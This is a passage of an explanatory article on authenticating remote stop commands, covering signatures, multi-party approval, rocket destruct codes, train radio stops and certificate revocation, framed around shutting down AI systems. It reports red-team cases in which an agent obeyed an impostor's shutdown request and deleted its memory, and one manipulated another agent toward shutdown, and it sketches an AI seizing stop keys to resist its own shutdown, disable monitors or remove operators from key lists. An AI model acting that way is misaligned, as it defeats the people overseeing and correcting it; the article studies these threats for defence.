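# Cryptographic authentication and multi-party authorization of stop commands

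## What a stop command must prove, and the two ways it can fail

An emergency stop halts a machine or service while it is running. A button is enough when the person using it is beside the machine, but when the stop command travels over a network, the machine must be able to tell a genuine command from a forged one. Cryptography lets the machine check where the command came from and whether anyone altered it on the way. Some systems also require several people to approve the same command, which is called multi-party authorization. Operators already use one or both methods to destroy rockets that go off course, revoke website certificates and freeze cryptocurrency contracts.

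Authenticating stop commands became a practical concern for AI in June 2026, when a letter from the US government led the developer Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, one of them used by hundreds of millions of people. If one message can have that effect, it matters who is allowed to send it and how the receiving machine can verify the sender.

### The order and the command

The US government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality, as the legal scholar Oren Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Global access to Fable 5 returned on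 July 1, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

The letter was a stop order, meaning a decision by a person or authority that a system must stop. To switch off any servers, Anthropic had to turn the order into stop commands, the messages that tell particular machines to carry it out. An attacker could forge either one. People who receive a suspicious letter can telephone the supposed sender, but a machine can apply only the checks that its engineers built into it. Anthropic had spent much of that day on the telephone with officials, so it had little reason to doubt where the letter came from. A company that received the same letter at night, with no earlier contact, would have found it harder to tell whether it was genuine.

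Perez makes a related distinction between the technical means of interrupting a system and the authority to use them, and argues that lawmakers who talk of "kill switches" tend to focus on the means. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would however give that authority to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who could order a large AI company to stop or restrict a system after a serious incident, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. But the bill contains no clause on how the company should check that an order comes from the Secretary.

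The bill's penalties make that gap more serious. A company that defies a genuine order risks up to $20 million a day, and requesting reconsideration does not suspend the order. The bill sets no penalty for obeying a forgery, so a company in doubt would have good reason to stop before checking whether the order is genuine, which is what a forger would want. The bill is still some way from becoming law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November.

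### False stops and failed stops

A false stop is a stop that nobody with authority ordered, or that someone with authority ordered abusively. A failed stop is a legitimate stop that takes effect too late or not at all. A false stop would immediately affect businesses that rely on the model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that the sudden loss of a model could disrupt the work built on it. The harm from a failed stop depends on what the system does while it keeps running.

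Measures against one kind of failure tend to feed the other, even in very simple machines. Perez describes how Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing the stop buttons on its escalators, for fear that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Signs do not guarantee a stop either. At a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, riders walked past a trapped man for more than twenty minutes without pressing a marked button, and he later died. (Strictly, that was a failure before any stop order existed: everyone present had the authority and nobody used it.)

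Authentication brings the same trade-off into software. Suppose a company runs 400 AI agents that issue refunds with little supervision. At 3 a.m. the operator on duty sees them paying the wrong customers. If her approval alone is enough, her stop command ends the payments within a minute, but if the company requires a second approval, she must first wake a colleague.

In an invented example, a thief has a 2% chance each year of getting hold of any one approver's credentials, and there is a 10% chance on any night that the colleague does not answer in time. Requiring two approvals instead of one lowers the yearly chance that a thief can cause a false stop from 2% to 0.04% (0.02 × 0.02). But it also creates a 10% chance of a failed stop, because the operator can no longer act alone. The 0.04% is optimistic because it holds only if the two thefts are independent, and one phishing email might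 catch both people. Naming a third approver and accepting any two of the three (a quorum) restores much of the lost reliability.

Sometimes the check shuts out the person best placed to act. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent has let a connected oven overheat, and only a child is in the room. The child has no account, so the oven has no basis for accepting the child's command, though a plain physical button would have worked.

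It would help to know which failure is more common with AI. Perez had two language models code 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that in roughly 80% of them nobody stopped the system. In the incidents where systems acted autonomously, the technical capacity to stop was mostly what was missing. This is only weak evidence that failed stops are more common than needless ones, because the incidents come from a database of harm that AI systems caused, which is unlikely to include many harms from needlessly switching an AI system off.

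### What a signature proves

The usual way to authenticate a command is with a digital signature, which is data that a signer creates with a private key and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The private key is a secret number, and the public key is computed from it. The signer can publish the public key because nobody knows a practical way to recover the private key from it on an ordinary computer.

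One widely used family, Schnorr signatures, shows why this works. Everyone agrees on a starting point $G$ on a mathematical curve and on a rule for adding points together. The signer's private key is a number $x$, and the public key is $P = xG$, the result of adding $G$ to itself $x$ times. To sign a message $m$, the signer picks a fresh secret number $r$ and computes

$$R = rG, \qquad c = H(R, P, m), \qquad s = r + cx.$$

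Here $H$ is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably when the input changes at all. The signature is the pair $(R, s)$. The receiving machine recomputes $c$ from the message in front of it and checks whether

$$sG = R + cP.$$

The two sides match for a genuine signature because $sG = rG + cxG$. If an attacker changes "halt agent 12" to "halt agent 13", $c$ changes and the equation fails. The attacker would need $x$ to make it hold again.

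A message authentication code (MAC) does a similar job with a single secret key that sender and receiver share. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message, and the receiver recomputes the tag and checks that the two match. MACs are fast and compact, but any machine that can check a tag can also make one. If all 400 refund agents shared one MAC key, an attacker who broke into any of them could halt the rest. With signatures, each agent holds only the public key, which cannot be used to issue commands. A MAC also cannot show an outside investigator which of the two parties made the tag.

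A valid signature proves that a particular private key was used to sign a particular message. Before acting, the receiving machine also needs a trustworthy list of which keys may stop which systems, since a valid signature can come from someone who isn't authorized to stop that system. It also needs evidence that the message is recent, because an attacker can record a genuine command and send it again. The signed message therefore has to name the target and the action, and include something like a serial number or an expiry time.

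Without cryptographic authentication or multi-party authorization, an AI agent can obey a shutdown request from an impostor. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) tried to take control of a live agent on the chat service Discord by changing a researcher's display name to match its owner's. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent saw that the researcher's permanent user ID did not match the owner's and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. There the agent relied on the name and the tone of the conversation. It accepted a request to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and reassigned administrative access. This was one success after several failed attempts by different researchers, so it doesn't show how often such attacks would work. But the agent could have checked the user ID again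 and didn't, and a check that the agent can skip is a poor basis for a stop command.

Even a perfect check cannot show that the signer acted freely, understood the situation or was right. A valid signature on the June directive would not have resolved Anthropic's objection, because the dispute was about the evidence. The company argued that a narrow way around Fable's safeguards did not justify recalling the model.

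### Who might attack the stop

Signatures work best against an outsider, someone with no legitimate access, who cannot forge a valid stop command without the private key. The outsider can still try to steal the key, and signatures do not prevent them from blocking the network so that a genuine command never arrives.

An insider already holds a key. If a disgruntled employee uses one to halt the company's agents, the command passes every cryptographic check, so the machine accepts it. Requiring a second person's approval helps prevent this, but it also lets a disgruntled employee block a necessary stop by withholding approval. Each additional required approval gives one more person that power.

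A coerced keyholder is an honest person acting under threat from a criminal or an official exceeding their powers. A signature made under threat verifies just like one given freely. Spreading the keys among people in different places and organizations makes coercion harder, but it also makes the keyholders harder to gather in an emergency.

The fourth adversary is an AI system that has obtained credentials. It might try to prevent its own shutdown or to shut down something else, such as a monitor. A crude version of the second has already occurred in a test. Shapira and colleagues persuaded an agent to treat a shared document as its constitution, then added a "holiday" when the agent was to make other agents shut down. When reminded of the holiday, the agent emailed another agent and tried to manipulate it into shutting down. That agent could only use persuasion, but one that found a stop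 key in a file it could read would not need to persuade anyone. It is easy to imagine an agent searching for such a key, given that agents broke out of an OpenAI test in July 2026 and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face.

Perez distinguishes a model, which produces only text, from the ordinary program that holds passwords and keys and turns that text into actions. An AI system can therefore sign only with the keys that program can access, and a developer can deny it access to stop keys. The controls that enforce a stop must also be kept out of the program's reach, because an agent able to edit the list of authorized keys could remove its operators from it.

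### From decision to halt

Cryptography covers only part of the path between noticing a danger and ending it.

| Step | What happens | A typical way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A person or a monitoring program notices the danger | The harm builds up in steps too small to raise an alarm |
| Decide | Someone with authority gives the stop order | People disagree about the evidence or about who is in charge |
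| Approve | Other keyholders confirm, where the rules require it | A keyholder is asleep or unwilling |
| Sign | A device holding the private key signs the stop command | The key is lost, or locked in a building nobody can enter |
| Deliver | The network carries the command to every target | An outage or an attacker blocks it |
| Verify | Each machine checks the signature, the signer's authority and the date | The machine has an old list of keys or a wrong clock |
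| Execute | The machine halts and reports back | Copies or subordinate agents run on elsewhere |

Verification is very quick. The 2011 paper that introduced Ed25519, a popular Schnorr-type signature scheme, reports that checking one signature took 273,364 processor cycles on an Intel chip of the time, or about 0.11 milliseconds at 2.4 gigahertz. Processors have improved since.

Stop commands can also be executed quickly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for a legal framework for AI agents, says that revoking an agent's credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of subordinate agents. It also reports a claim by the chipmaker NVIDIA that its own Sentry design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its permitted boundary. That claim appears to describe an automatic response, which nobody decides on or approves at the moment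 of the halt.

When people are involved, stopping a model can take hours. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the events of June 12. Officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The letter followed at about 5:30, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., some nine hours after the ultimatum and about four and a half after the letter. The two sides spent the four hours or so before the letter disagreeing. Some of the time after it must have gone to engineering, though how much is unreported.

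In the refund example, the delay from requiring a second approval also comes mostly from waiting for the colleague. Checking her signature adds about a ninth of a millisecond, but if she takes ten minutes to wake up and find her key, the agents keep paying the wrong customers during that time.

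## Rockets and trains: authenticated destruct codes and unauthenticated emergency stops

Rocket and train designers disagree about whether a radio stop command needs protection, because a forged command would destroy a rocket but make a train brake to a standstill. Railway engineers have long treated a stationary train as safe, so the European train control standard allowed two kinds of emergency stop to be sent without any cryptographic check.

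### Destroying a rocket on command

A flight termination system ends the flight of a rocket that has gone off course, before it can fall on people. In the traditional arrangement, a safety officer on the ground tracks the rocket and sends two radio commands if it crosses a set limit. The arm command readies the explosive circuits, and on many liquid-fuelled rockets it also shuts down the engines. The destruct command fires charges that split the tanks or the motor casing. The receiver ignores a destruct command unless an arm command came first. This makes one burst of interference unlikely to destroy the rocket, but it doesn't stop an attacker who knows both commands from sending them.

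Older receivers recognized each command as a combination of audio tones on a radio carrier. The tones were not much of a secret, so launch ranges relied partly on signal strength, keeping a powerful carrier switched on during the flight to block weaker signals. Later "secure" receivers respond only to a long sequence of tone pairs, which the range chooses for one launch and keeps secret. The sequence works like a one-time password. Anyone listening learns it when the officer sends it, but a replay attack is useless because the rocket has already been destroyed. The newer Enhanced Flight Termination System, developed for US ranges, sends encrypted digital messages instead of tones.

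A secret code adds a new way to fail, because a receiver loaded with the wrong code will reject a genuine command. Crews therefore test the receivers before launch, and a rocket usually carries two of them, each with its own battery and its own route to the explosives. Either chain can destroy the rocket alone. If each had an independent 3% chance of failing when the officer sends a genuine command, both would fail in 0.09% of cases. But adding the second chain also makes it more likely that an electrical fault will destroy a healthy rocket.

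RCC 319, the flight termination standard of the US Range Commanders Council, sets a reliability requirement that engineers usually quote as 0.999 at 95% confidence. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take 2,995 consecutive successes, since 0.999 to the power of 2,995 is just under 0.05. Engineers can't destroy that many rockets in tests, so they have to rely on redundancy, design analysis and tests of individual parts. The requirement covers only failures to stop, so a system could meet it and still be easy to trigger falsely.

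Authentication does not prevent other kinds of failure. In May 2017 safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron rocket after they lost its data. The company later blamed a contractor's ground equipment and said that the rocket had been flying normally. The command was genuine and the officials were authorized to send it, so checking the sender would not have saved the rocket. In April 2023 the termination system on SpaceX's first full Starship flight fired its charges but failed to destroy the rocket promptly, and the rocket held together for about 40 seconds.

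Starship's system was autonomous, so no officer had to send a command. Computers on board compare the rocket's position and speed with limits that engineers load before launch, and fire the charges if the rocket breaks them. SpaceX began relying on such a system for its Falcon 9 rocket in February 2017. Without a radio command, attackers have no code to steal or link to jam, and nobody has to react within seconds. The system depends instead on its software, its navigation sensors and the file of limits. An attacker would try to alter the file before launch or feed the sensors a false position, so engineers have to authenticate the file rather than the command. They also lose the ability to stop the rocket for a reason that nobody wrote into the rules.

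### How a train checks its commands

The European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS) can replace trackside signals with radio messages. A control centre called a radio block centre sends each train a movement authority, which sets how far the train may go and how fast. If the driver exceeds either limit, an onboard computer applies the brakes. *How secure is ERTMS?* (Bloomfield et al., 2012), a security review for the British government and rail industry, sums up the design philosophy as "if in doubt, stop the train".

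The messages travel over GSM-R, a railway version of the second-generation mobile phone network. Its encryption is weak, so a protocol called EuroRadio has to protect the messages from forgery. *EuroRadio FIS Safety Layer* (2023), from UNISIG, a consortium of signalling manufacturers, specifies the protocol. The train and the control centre already share a long-term secret key. When they connect, each sends the other a fresh random number. Each then combines the two numbers with the long-term key to compute a session key for that connection alone, and proves that it has the session key by sending a MAC made with it.

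From then on, every ordinary message carries a 64-bit MAC. The MAC calculation includes the receiver's identity and a flag for the message's direction, so an attacker cannot bounce a message back to its sender. The application on top of EuroRadio adds a timestamp, and the receiver discards any message whose timestamp is not later than the previous message's.

The specification prioritises keeping trains connected over strict security in one case. Both sides check that the long-term key is still valid before they connect, but they stay connected if it expires during the connection, so an operator who forgets to renew a key does not cut off a moving train.

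### The stops that need no MAC

EuroRadio also had a high-priority channel whose messages carried no MAC. According to *An Attack Against Message Authentication in the ERTMS Train to Trackside Communication* (Chothia, Ordean et al., 2017), only two messages could use it: the unconditional emergency stop and the conditional emergency stop, which applies only if the train has not yet passed a given point. Anyone who could get a message onto the channel could therefore stop a train without the session key. The train had to acknowledge either stop in a message with a MAC. Revoking the stop also required a MAC, so only someone with the session key could release the train.

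That asymmetry would suit some AI systems. A company could let any employee pause the 400 refund agents from the earlier example but require an authenticated command to restart them. A needless pause would delay some refunds, while a forged restart could send money to the wrong customers again.

The high-priority channel was fairly crude. UNISIG's *EuroRadio FIS* (2023), which contains the version of the specification that Chothia and colleagues studied (3.2.0), limits these messages to 25 bytes and describes their transmission as "unreliable and non-safe", which in effect means that the train may not receive them and the application has to repeat them if necessary. The channel existed only on connections that reserve a line for one train, as in an old-fashioned telephone call. On connections that share capacity between trains, the equipment dropped high-priority messages.

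The newer UNISIG specification lets either side close a connection without authentication because closing it "impacts only on availability". The same reasoning supports exempting an emergency stop. If a halted train is safe, a forged stop can cause delay but no accident, whereas a check that wrongly rejects a genuine stop could lead to deaths.

Saving time is another possible reason, but a weak one. Chothia and colleagues found that computing a EuroRadio MAC takes about 10 microseconds, during which a train at 200 km/h travels roughly half a millimetre. Transmitting the MAC's 64 extra bits at GSM-R's top data rate of 14 kilobits per second takes longer, about 4.6 milliseconds, or 25 centimetres of travel. That is trivial beside the distance a fast train needs to brake.

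A better reason for exempting emergency stops from authentication is that a train whose copy of the session key became corrupted would reject every authenticated stop. But the exemption covers only part of this risk. The train accepted high-priority messages only after setting up an authenticated session, so a train that never had a working key could not receive the unauthenticated stop either.

UNISIG has since changed this part of the specification. Version 4.0.0, dated July 2023, no longer lists high-priority data as a message type, and the only messages without a MAC are the one that opens the handshake and the one that closes the connection. This version covers only the layer that protects messages, and a separate specification defines the emergency stops. Equipment built to older versions can remain in service for many years.

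### What a formal analysis found

The missing MAC seems to make forgery easy, but finding out what else an attacker could do requires a more systematic check. *A Formal Security Analysis of ERTMS Train to Trackside Protocols* (de Ruiter, Thomas and Chothia, 2016) models EuroRadio in ProVerif, a program that tries to prove security properties of protocols. The attacker in the model can read, block, alter or insert any message on the network, but cannot break the cryptography. The model allows any number of trains and control centres to run at once.

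To test whether the keys stay secret, the researchers had the model encrypt a secret value with them and publish the result. ProVerif showed that the attacker could not learn the value. To test authentication, they marked each point where one side sent or received a message, then checked whether every message received matched one the other side had sent. To test for replay, they also required each received message to match a different sent message.

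| Could the attacker... | Ordinary messages | High-priority stops |
|---|---|---|
| learn the keys? | No | No |
| insert a forged message? | No | Yes |
| replay an old message? | No | Yes |
| change the order of messages? | No | Yes |
| delete a message without the receiver noticing? | Yes | Yes |

The missing MAC leads almost directly to forged stops. Deletion is a less obvious attack, but it matters more for failed stops. Each timestamp only has to be later than the previous one, so a receiver cannot detect missing messages. An attacker could delete an emergency stop and let the train continue into danger. The control centre would notice that no acknowledgement had come back, but it might be unable to get another message through. De Ruiter and colleagues suggested numbering the messages so that a gap would reveal a deletion.

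As a partial remedy, the standard already lets a railway set its trains to brake if they receive no valid message for a certain time. By default, however, the time limit is infinite, so the train does not react. Setting a finite limit could halt trains in places without radio coverage, although the control centre can warn a train about those places in advance.

The analysis also found that the specification did not require a train to check that it had reached the control centre it meant to contact, so an attacker could redirect the train to a different genuine centre. The tests covered only three consecutive messages sent from the train to the centre, while a real emergency stop is sent from the centre to the train. The MAC works similarly in both directions, so the main findings probably apply to emergency stops too. De Ruiter and colleagues also cautioned that inserting data into a live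 GSM-R connection might be difficult.

They recommended adding a MAC to emergency stop messages and still handling them first. If a key became corrupted, staff could make a voice call instead.

### Breaking the MAC itself

ProVerif models cryptography as perfect. In the next study, Chothia and colleagues dropped that assumption and asked whether an attacker could forge an ordinary message, such as a movement authority, despite its MAC. A false movement authority is more dangerous than a false stop because it could send a train into an occupied stretch of track.

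EuroRadio builds its MAC from DES, an encryption method from 1977 whose 56-bit keys are now short enough to guess by trying them all. It splits a message into 64-bit blocks $X_1, \dots, X_q$ and works through them with three keys, starting from $H_0 = 0$:

$$H_i = E_{K_1}(H_{i-1} \oplus X_i) \quad \text{for } i < q,$$

$$\text{MAC} = E_{K_3}\big(D_{K_2}(E_{K_1}(H_{q-1} \oplus X_q))\big).$$

Here $E$ encrypts, $D$ decrypts and $\oplus$ combines two blocks bit by bit. Only the last block gets the protection of all three keys.

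The attack begins with a collision, two different messages with the same MAC under the same session key. Because the last step of the MAC calculation is reversible, equal MACs imply that the inputs to that step were equal. $K_1$ is the only key that affects those inputs, so an attacker can try every possible $K_1$ until the two messages produce the same input. Chothia and colleagues estimated that this search would take about 30 minutes on rented computers and cost just under $49,000. With $K_1$, an attacker can construct a false message that produces the same input to the last step as an earlier genuine message, and reuse the genuine message's MAC without learning the other two keys. The researchers did this with messages they had generated themselves, not on a railway.

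Collisions are rare. With about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible MACs, an attacker needs about 610 million messages under one key for a 1% chance of seeing a collision. At 32 bytes a message, that is 19.5 gigabytes. The paper gives this as 23 days of traffic from one train sending 10 kilobits per second, but at that rate it would take about 180 days. The 23-day figure fits 10 kilo*bytes* per second. Trains normally change session keys far sooner than either figure, when they start up or move to another control centre.

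An attacker who watched a whole network would be more likely to see a collision. Chothia and colleagues considered 4,000 trains a day, each with a ten-hour session at 10 kilobits per second. The chance of at least one collision reaches 1% after 45 days and about 50% after eight years. The attacker would have to tap the cables behind a national radio network. The UK's Rail Safety and Standards Board agreed that the attack was possible in theory but thought it harder than breaking into a key management centre or bribing staff. The attacker would also have to jam the radio so that the control centre could not correct the false authority.

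A simple defence is to change the session key more often. Chothia and colleagues calculated that a limit of 4,496 messages per session would reduce the yearly chance of a collision to one in a million, even against someone who monitored 5,000 sessions a day. Existing equipment can already end a session and start another, so the limit would need no new message format.

### What railway users now recommend

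In October 2023, security specialists from several European railways proposed the larger change of running EuroRadio inside TLS, the protocol that protects web connections (ERTMS Users Group, *Recommended Security Measures Future TSI*, 2023). TLS would guard against forgery, and the old MAC, which the specialists call insecure, would only have to catch accidental errors. Trains and control centres would prove their identities with certificates instead of keys shared in advance.

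That would make key distribution more practical. Bloomfield and colleagues estimated that Britain might have to manage as many as 400,000 EuroRadio keys, and considered it impractical to distribute them offline, as the standards then required. But somebody has to issue, renew and revoke certificates, and a train with an expired certificate may be unable to connect.

The group also wants operators to sign the messages from balises, the transponders between the rails that tell a passing train where it is. At the time of the 2012 review, balises offered no authentication. An attacker could place a false one on the track, and trains have to react to certain commands even from a balise they did not expect. But the proposal allows a balise message to be accepted "for safety reasons" when its signature is missing or invalid. An attacker could exploit that exception by leaving the signature out,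 so the safety of the exception would depend on which messages it covered. The proposals are not binding, and the group told railways not to put them in their tenders yet, since the current standards do not permit them. No technical design for balise signatures existed.

### Is a stopped train safe?

Passengers may still be in danger after a train stops. Bloomfield and colleagues list an emergency stop followed by an uncontrolled evacuation onto the track among the outcomes that could kill people. They also note that an attacker can choose when and where to stop a train, for example in a tunnel. A system that treats every stop as equally safe does not account for where the train stops.

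A forged stop can also be hard to undo. De Ruiter and colleagues describe a train that receives one and stops in an area without radio coverage. The control centre does not know what has happened and cannot send the authenticated message that would release the train, so the driver has to follow special procedures. The stopped train delays those behind it, and crews and rolling stock end up in the wrong places.

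Defenders of the exemption could fairly reply that a MAC would not prevent most of this disruption, because an attacker with a radio can jam the signal instead, and a train also halts when it fails to find a balise listed in its movement authority. But a MAC would block forged stops, which can target one train at a chosen moment while the network appears to work normally, and it would add almost no delay. Attackers have already used unauthenticated stop commands in Poland, where a forged radio signal halted about 20 trains in August 2023. In July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers could send false brake commands to the devices at the rear of American trains.

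Repeated false stops could lead staff to ignore a genuine one. Suppose a line has one genuine emergency stop a year and an attacker adds a forged one every week. Then 52 of the 53 stops are false, and staff have good reason to assume that the next one is too. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the driver can override the entire train control system. A driver who gets used to doing so might override the genuine stop. Their review offers scenarios rather than incident counts, so how often staff would react this way is unknown. Still, the risk undermines the case for the exemption, which exists to make sure that a genuine stop works.

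## Web certificate revocation and software updates: keeping old messages from being replayed

A train and its control centre agree on a new key for every connection, so authenticated messages recorded during one connection are useless in later ones. Many remote stops, such as revoking a web certificate, have to work without such a connection. A web certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular website. Thieves who steal the matching private key can impersonate the site, so the authority revokes the certificate. Revocation is in effect a signed stop command to millions of browsers, which share no secret with the authority and may be switched off when it acts.

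The signature prevents forgery, but an attacker can still resend genuine messages later.

### Two kinds of replay

Suppose the operator of the 400 refund agents stops them on Monday and restarts them on Tuesday after fixing the fault. On Wednesday an attacker resends Monday's stop command. Its signature is still valid, so agents that check only the signature halt again, which is a false stop.

An attacker can also make a stop fail. Suppose the company sends the agents a signed all-clear every day, and on Thursday the operator orders another stop. An attacker who controls the network blocks the stop command and resends Wednesday's all-clear. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, call the software-update equivalent a freeze attack. This is the harder replay to defend against, because a machine can recognize a message it has seen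 before but can't tell that a newer one was blocked.

Web certificates largely avoid the first problem. Revocation is permanent, and a site that recovers from a theft gets a new certificate with a new serial number. Replaying the old revocation doesn't affect the new certificate, because the revocation applies only to the old serial number. Most of the web's difficulties have come from old messages saying that a certificate had not been revoked.

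### Four ways to show that a message is recent

In a **random challenge**, the receiver sends the signer a random number, called a nonce. The signer includes the nonce in the signed reply, and the receiver checks that it matches. MIT's *Replay Prevention in Authentication Systems* explains that a recording fails this check because an old message cannot contain random data generated later. Microsoft offers the check in a toolkit for AI agents, where one agent sends another a 16-byte nonce to sign and ignores any saved result from an earlier check. The method needs a working link in both directions and a signer that is online. It also suits questions better than commands, since an unprompted stop command can't contain a nonce unless the receiver supplied one in advance.

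With a counter, the signer numbers each message, and the receiver stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects anything that isn't higher. This needs no clock or return link, but it needs durable memory. If an engineer restores a machine from a month-old backup, the counter is restored too, and the machine will again accept messages from the past month. The receiver also can't tell from a counter that a newer message exists, so a counter doesn't protect against a freeze.

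Someone who briefly controls the signing key can sign a message with an enormous counter value, after which the receiver rejects every genuine message as old. The specification of The Update Framework, a widely used design for secure software updates, calls this a fast-forward attack. Under the specification, receivers recover by deleting their stored counter values when the owner replaces the affected keys.

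The signer puts a timestamp in the message, and the receiver rejects anything older than, say, five minutes. To catch a replay within those five minutes, the receiver also keeps a list of recent messages and discards duplicates. Both sides need accurate clocks. If the receiver's clock runs ten minutes fast, a genuine stop command looks ten minutes old and the receiver rejects it. A 2011 mailing-list post, *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*, complained that the clocks of ordinary computers were often wrong. Browsers at the time also revealed their clock setting when they opened a secure connection, so an attacker could choose a recorded message that would look recent.

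For devices without a reliable clock, *Epoch Markers* (Fossati, Pan and Bormann, 2025) proposes a dedicated system that sends all participants a shared "tick". Receivers use the latest tick to judge whether a message is fresh. An attacker who blocks the ticks could presumably leave a device relying on an old one, so that it accepts old messages as fresh.

The signer gives each message an expiry date and has to replace the message before then. The receiver can treat silence past that date as a warning, because an honest signer would have sent a newer message. The drawbacks are that the signer must re-sign regularly and that the receiver can't tell a signer failure from an attack. Expiry also depends on the receiver's clock. An attacker can set the clock back so that the receiver still accepts an old all-clear, or set it forward so that every message expires at once.

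### What a stop command should contain

No single method covers both replays, so a stop system needs a combination. A command for the refund agents might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Stop | Use of the message as a restart |
| Target | Refund agents 1–400 | Use against another system |
| Scope | Payments only | A wider halt than the operator ordered |
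| Epoch | 7 | Replay after a restart |
| Message number | 31 | Replay or reordering within the epoch |
| Time issued | 7 October 2026, 03:04 UTC | Confusion in a later investigation |
| Key | Operator 2 | Use of a key that has no authority over these agents |
| Signature | Covers every field above | Alteration |

The epoch number counts the system's running periods and increases at every authorized restart. During epoch 7, for example, each agent stores the number 7 and obeys a stop command for that epoch. The restart command names epoch 8, and the agent saves that number before it resumes work. If an attacker then resends the old stop command, the agent ignores it because epoch 7 is over. Resending the old restart command after a second stop doesn't work either, because a restart has to name an epoch that the agent has not yet used.

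Epoch numbers can make a stop fail if the operator's records are out of date. An operator who missed the restart would send a stop for epoch 7, and the agents would reject it. The agents should therefore report their current epoch when they reject a command.

The sample stop command has no expiry date because one could cause a failed stop. If the command expired after an hour, an agent that had been offline for two hours would reconnect, find that the command had expired and keep paying. The command can safely stay valid until the next restart, when the epoch number makes it useless. An all-clear does need an expiry date, because it becomes dangerous as it ages.

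### Revocation lists and status checks

Certificate authorities first announced revocations in certificate revocation lists (CRLs), which are signed lists of the serial numbers of certificates that browsers should reject. According to Feisty Duck, a web security publisher, CRLs did not scale because a user might encounter certificates from many authorities in one day. Reasonable safety would have required downloading every authority's list daily, and the lists grew as more sites adopted encryption.

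The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) instead lets a browser ask about one certificate. A server called a responder returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The answer also includes *thisUpdate*, the time at which the status was known to be correct, and *nextUpdate*, the time by which newer information will be available. A browser can reuse the answer until *nextUpdate*. If the authority revokes the certificate in the meantime, an attacker can keep presenting the old "good" answer.

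OCSP offers a nonce to prevent replay, but responders may leave it out of their responses. An attacker can intercept a request that contains a nonce and reply with an older response that has none. Sharma's *Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Nonce Extension*, the current standard for this feature, suggests shortening the time between *thisUpdate* and *nextUpdate* to limit how long an old response can be replayed.

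Omitting the nonce lets a responder sign one answer and send it to everyone who checks the same certificate. With nonces, a million visitors a day would require a million signatures. The 2011 mailing-list post says that the certificate authority Verisign dropped the nonce as a "performance optimisation" and that others copied it.

### When no answer comes

A status check can fail without an answer of "revoked", for example because the responder is down or sends something the browser can't verify. The software calling the check has to decide how to treat these cases, according to a comment in the bug tracker of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, says most OCSP software carries on when this happens.

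Connecting even when the responder doesn't answer makes the revocation check nearly useless against a capable attacker. Someone who can redirect a victim to a fake website can usually also block the victim's query to the responder, and then doesn't need to replay an old answer. But refusing to connect would have let one broken responder cut users off from every site that relied on it. *Schedule published*, an article on the news site heise online, describes the responders as notoriously overloaded and unstable.

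Proceeding without an answer did not always prevent outages either. In November 2020, Apple's responder became very slow without failing completely, and Macs had trouble opening applications while they waited for it. A rule for missing answers therefore also needs a limit on how long to wait.

Engineers tried to make refusal practical with OCSP Must-Staple. The website fetches its own signed status and attaches ("staples") it to each connection, and a mark in the certificate requires browsers to refuse the site if the status is missing. A thief with the site's key could then use an old "good" answer only until it expired. The security researcher Scott Helme recalls that sites were reluctant to let their availability depend on a responder they did not control. Browser support never became widespread, and popular web servers handled stapling in ways that risked downtime, as Let's Encrypt's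 *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* acknowledges.

Let's Encrypt switched off its responders on August 6, 2025, mainly to protect privacy, because each request revealed to the authority which site a particular internet address was visiting. The service had also taken considerable resources to run every year. Let's Encrypt had stopped putting responder addresses in new certificates on May 7, 91 days earlier. Its certificates then lasted 90 days, so almost all of those that pointed to the responders had expired by the shutdown.

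Revocation again relies on lists, but browsers no longer need to fetch each one. Browser makers collect the lists, compress or select from them, and send the result to users. An attacker can still keep the latest version from reaching a user.

### Letting certificates expire

Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the harm when revocation fails. A proposal to the CA/Browser Forum (2019), where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, called shorter lifetimes the greatest mitigation then available for risks that the authorities had not addressed. It added that shorter lifetimes would make backdating certificates, which some authorities had done to get around new rules, less useful. The proposal failed, but Apple imposed a similar limit in its own products the following year.

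In April 2025 the forum agreed to shorten certificate lifetimes much further. Under the schedule in *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025), the maximum fell from 398 days to 200 on March 15, 2026. It will fall to 100 days on March 15, 2027 and to 47 on March 15, 2029. By then certificate authorities will also have to recheck control of a domain if their evidence is more than ten days old.

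If the revocation never arrives, a thief who steals a key on the day its certificate is issued could use it for more than a year with a 398-day certificate, or less than seven weeks with a 47-day one. Even 47 days is far too slow for an emergency stop. The shorter lifetime also means the site has to renew about eight times a year instead of once, and each missed renewal takes it offline without anyone having ordered a stop. Automation makes frequent renewal manageable, and renewing early leaves time for repairs. For example, a site that renews after 30 days has 17 days to fix a failure. Proposals for AI chips that run only while licensed also rely on permission that expires unless it is renewed.

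### How The Update Framework detects old messages

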